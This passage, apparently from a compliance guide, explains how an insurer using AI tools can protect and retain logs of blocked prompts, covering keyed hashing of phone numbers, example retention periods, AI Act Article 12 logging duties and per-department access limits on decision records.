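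An ordinary hash doesn't protect text that someone can guess. There are about a billion possible UK mobile numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within seconds. An intruder who knew everything in a prompt except the phone number could try each number until the hash matched. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key, prevents this if the insurer stores the key separately from the log.

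The insurer can also set different retention periods and access limits for each type of data. The periods here are only examples:

| Data | Location | Kept for | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records | Central log | 12 months | Security team and auditors |
| Blocked prompts | The application's own system | 30 days | Reviewers for that application |
| Claim documents and summaries | Claims system | As long as the claim file | Staff with access to the claim |

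Some complaints will arrive after the insurer has deleted the prompt, so the decision record has to be useful without it. If a complaint arrives sooner, the insurer should suspend deletion for the records involved.

The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't require the insurer to keep every prompt for that long. Article 12 explicitly requires logs to include input data only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, when a search leads to a match. The 2026 regulation confirms that EU data-protection law applies to personal data that companies process to meet the Act's requirements.

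The appliedAI Institute recommends defining who can access logs and under what conditions. PayPal does this for its log of rule changes, where central administrators can see every entry and business-unit administrators can see only those for their own units. The insurer could divide access to decision records the same way, so that a claims manager could look up blocks in the report tool but not in the staff-complaints assistant. It should also log each lookup, because otherwise someone with access to every department's records could search them unnoticed.
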